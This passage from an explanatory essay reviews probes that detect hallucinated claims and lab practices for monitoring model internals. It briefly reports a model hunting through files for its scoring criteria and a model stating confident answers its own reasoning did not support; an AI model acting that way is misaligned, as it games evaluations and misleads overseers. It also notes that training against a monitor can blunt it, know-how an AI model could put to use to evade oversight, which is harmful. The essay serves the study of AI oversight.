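A long reply can contain dozens of claims, so a single confidence score for the whole reply is of limited use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labeled each name, date and citation in the training texts as supported or not. Each probe then learned to score every token, and a detail's score was the highest among its tokens.

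They also trained stronger probes with LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the model's weights. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B and the share of errors the plain linear probe caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Errors caught by linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual replies) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% |
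| HealthBench (long medical replies) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% |
| MATH (maths problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 69% |

The HealthBench result is encouraging because the probe did as well there as on LongFact, even though its training data didn't include HealthBench. The TriviaQA result isn't evidence of transfer, because the training data included TriviaQA questions. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.92. This fits the finding that output confidence can outperform probes, at least on short answers.

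The probes weren't trained on maths either, so their MATH score is evidence that they detect more than invented names. But the researchers scored each maths solution by its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more tokens that could score high. If wrong solutions tended to be longer, length alone would account for part of the result.

Transfer also depended on the length of the training texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on long replies came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on short answers, while probes trained on short answers were about 0.10 behind specialised probes on long replies. An overseer therefore can't assume that a probe trained on trivia questions, which are much easier to label, will work well on long medical or legal answers.

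#### Whose confidence does the probe measure?

Probes with adapters also worked on text from other models. When Obeso and colleagues had one model read another's replies, the AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the reading model's own replies. The reading model has no access to the writing model's activations, so the probe can't detect doubt that doesn't show in the text. It probably responds to claims that look false or unfamiliar to the reading model. This is useful for checking facts, but it doesn't measure the writing model's confidence.

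The larger models were generally better detectors, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge needed to check a larger model's text. This could be a problem for overseers who hope to use a small trusted model to check a much more capable one.

#### How reliable are the warnings?

At a 10% false-alarm rate, a reply with 40 accurate names, dates and citations would produce about four false alarms. Obeso and colleagues judge the probes too unreliable for production. In a test where the system stopped and declined to answer whenever a score was too high, meaningfully reducing hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

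Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may come from the labels. In a separate test with planted errors, the labeling system caught 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details. The probes also don't directly target false relationships between real things, such as a real drug paired with the wrong disease.

### What laboratories report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes in detail how Anthropic monitored internal features on a large scale. Anthropic picked SAE features for concepts including reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. It sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. The system flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.

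Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score its work.

The system card's list of concepts doesn't include uncertainty, though the list isn't complete. The same procedure could monitor confidence without labeled answers, but a percentile cutoff recalibrated for each subject would flag about 1% of that subject's answers whether 2.5% or 93% of them were wrong.

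Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to keep the score low without changing the monitored behaviour.

Anthropic found unjustified confidence in a later model without using an uncertainty feature. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model sometimes gave confident final answers that its written reasoning didn't support. Anthropic found this by having another Claude model summarise about 1.5 million training episodes. On one visual puzzle, the reasoning amounted to guessing "B", but the reply claimed that only one option kept the diagonals consistent. The doubt was visible in the reasoning, so finding it didn't require access to activations.

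The same system card does include one internal signal related to doubt. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. When the model invented facts, some descriptions indicated that it represented them as fabrications. But Anthropic mostly applied the tool to transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, so the result doesn't show how well the tool would work as an alarm. The April system card also warns that such descriptions can contain invented details.

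Laboratories also measure confidence through behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. This looks more like greater willingness to answer than better recognition of likely errors.

No lab appears to have reported using an uncertainty feature to monitor a model, either in training or in public use. Labs don't publish all their safeguards, so some may use one without reporting it.

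### One score or several?

A single score might be high for the postmaster, the grey cat, the blurred sign and the board game, but the best response to each is different. The system should look up the postmaster, just suggest a name for the cat, ask for a sharper photo of the sign and perhaps have a person check the move in the game. A panel of probes, one for each cause of uncertainty, could help it choose among these responses. Scores based only on the output are poor at guiding this choice, since none worked best for every source of uncertainty on matched questions.

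A panel of probes also has drawbacks. Each probe needs its own training data and threshold, and may learn a shortcut such as detecting the style of rewritten questions. False alarms also add up. If four independent probes each flag 5% of good answers, together they flag about 19%.

Whether a panel of probes detects more problems than a single score depends on how the model represents uncertainty. Suppose first that all four causes of uncertainty move the activation 2 units along the same direction, with a standard deviation of 1. A single score with a 5% false-alarm rate then detects 64% of the uncertain cases, and extra probes on that direction add nothing.

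Now suppose each cause moves the activation 2 units along its own perpendicular direction. A single score that weights the four directions equally rises by only 1 unit for each cause and catches 26% of the cases. A panel with the same overall false-alarm rate needs a stricter threshold for each probe, but it still catches about 43%. So even an overseer who only wants an alarm does better with a panel when the causes have separate directions, though a single score is better when they share one.

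A single score can also combine several directions. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor at each layer of a model, extracted its most useful directions, and trained a final predictor on the scores along all of them. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, they reused directions from question answering to detect hallucinations more generally. The best single-layer logistic probe was 71% accurate, and combining the layers raised this to 82%. With another type of predictor, the gain was much smaller.

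They also trained probes to sort questions likely to cause hallucinations into six categories. The best probe was about 70% accurate, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. This suggests activations could help a system choose a response. However, the test set had only 50 questions, and the probes may have detected the wording or topic instead of the model's doubt.

The case for a single score is strongest when the system only has to decide whether to answer. The classifier built from three SAE features, described earlier, did this fairly well. An overseer could check a score like that first and consult the panel only when the score triggers a warning. The overseer would then use the panel to choose a response, which would add no false alarms. But the panel couldn't catch cases the score missed, so the score would still have to respond to every kind of uncertainty that matters.
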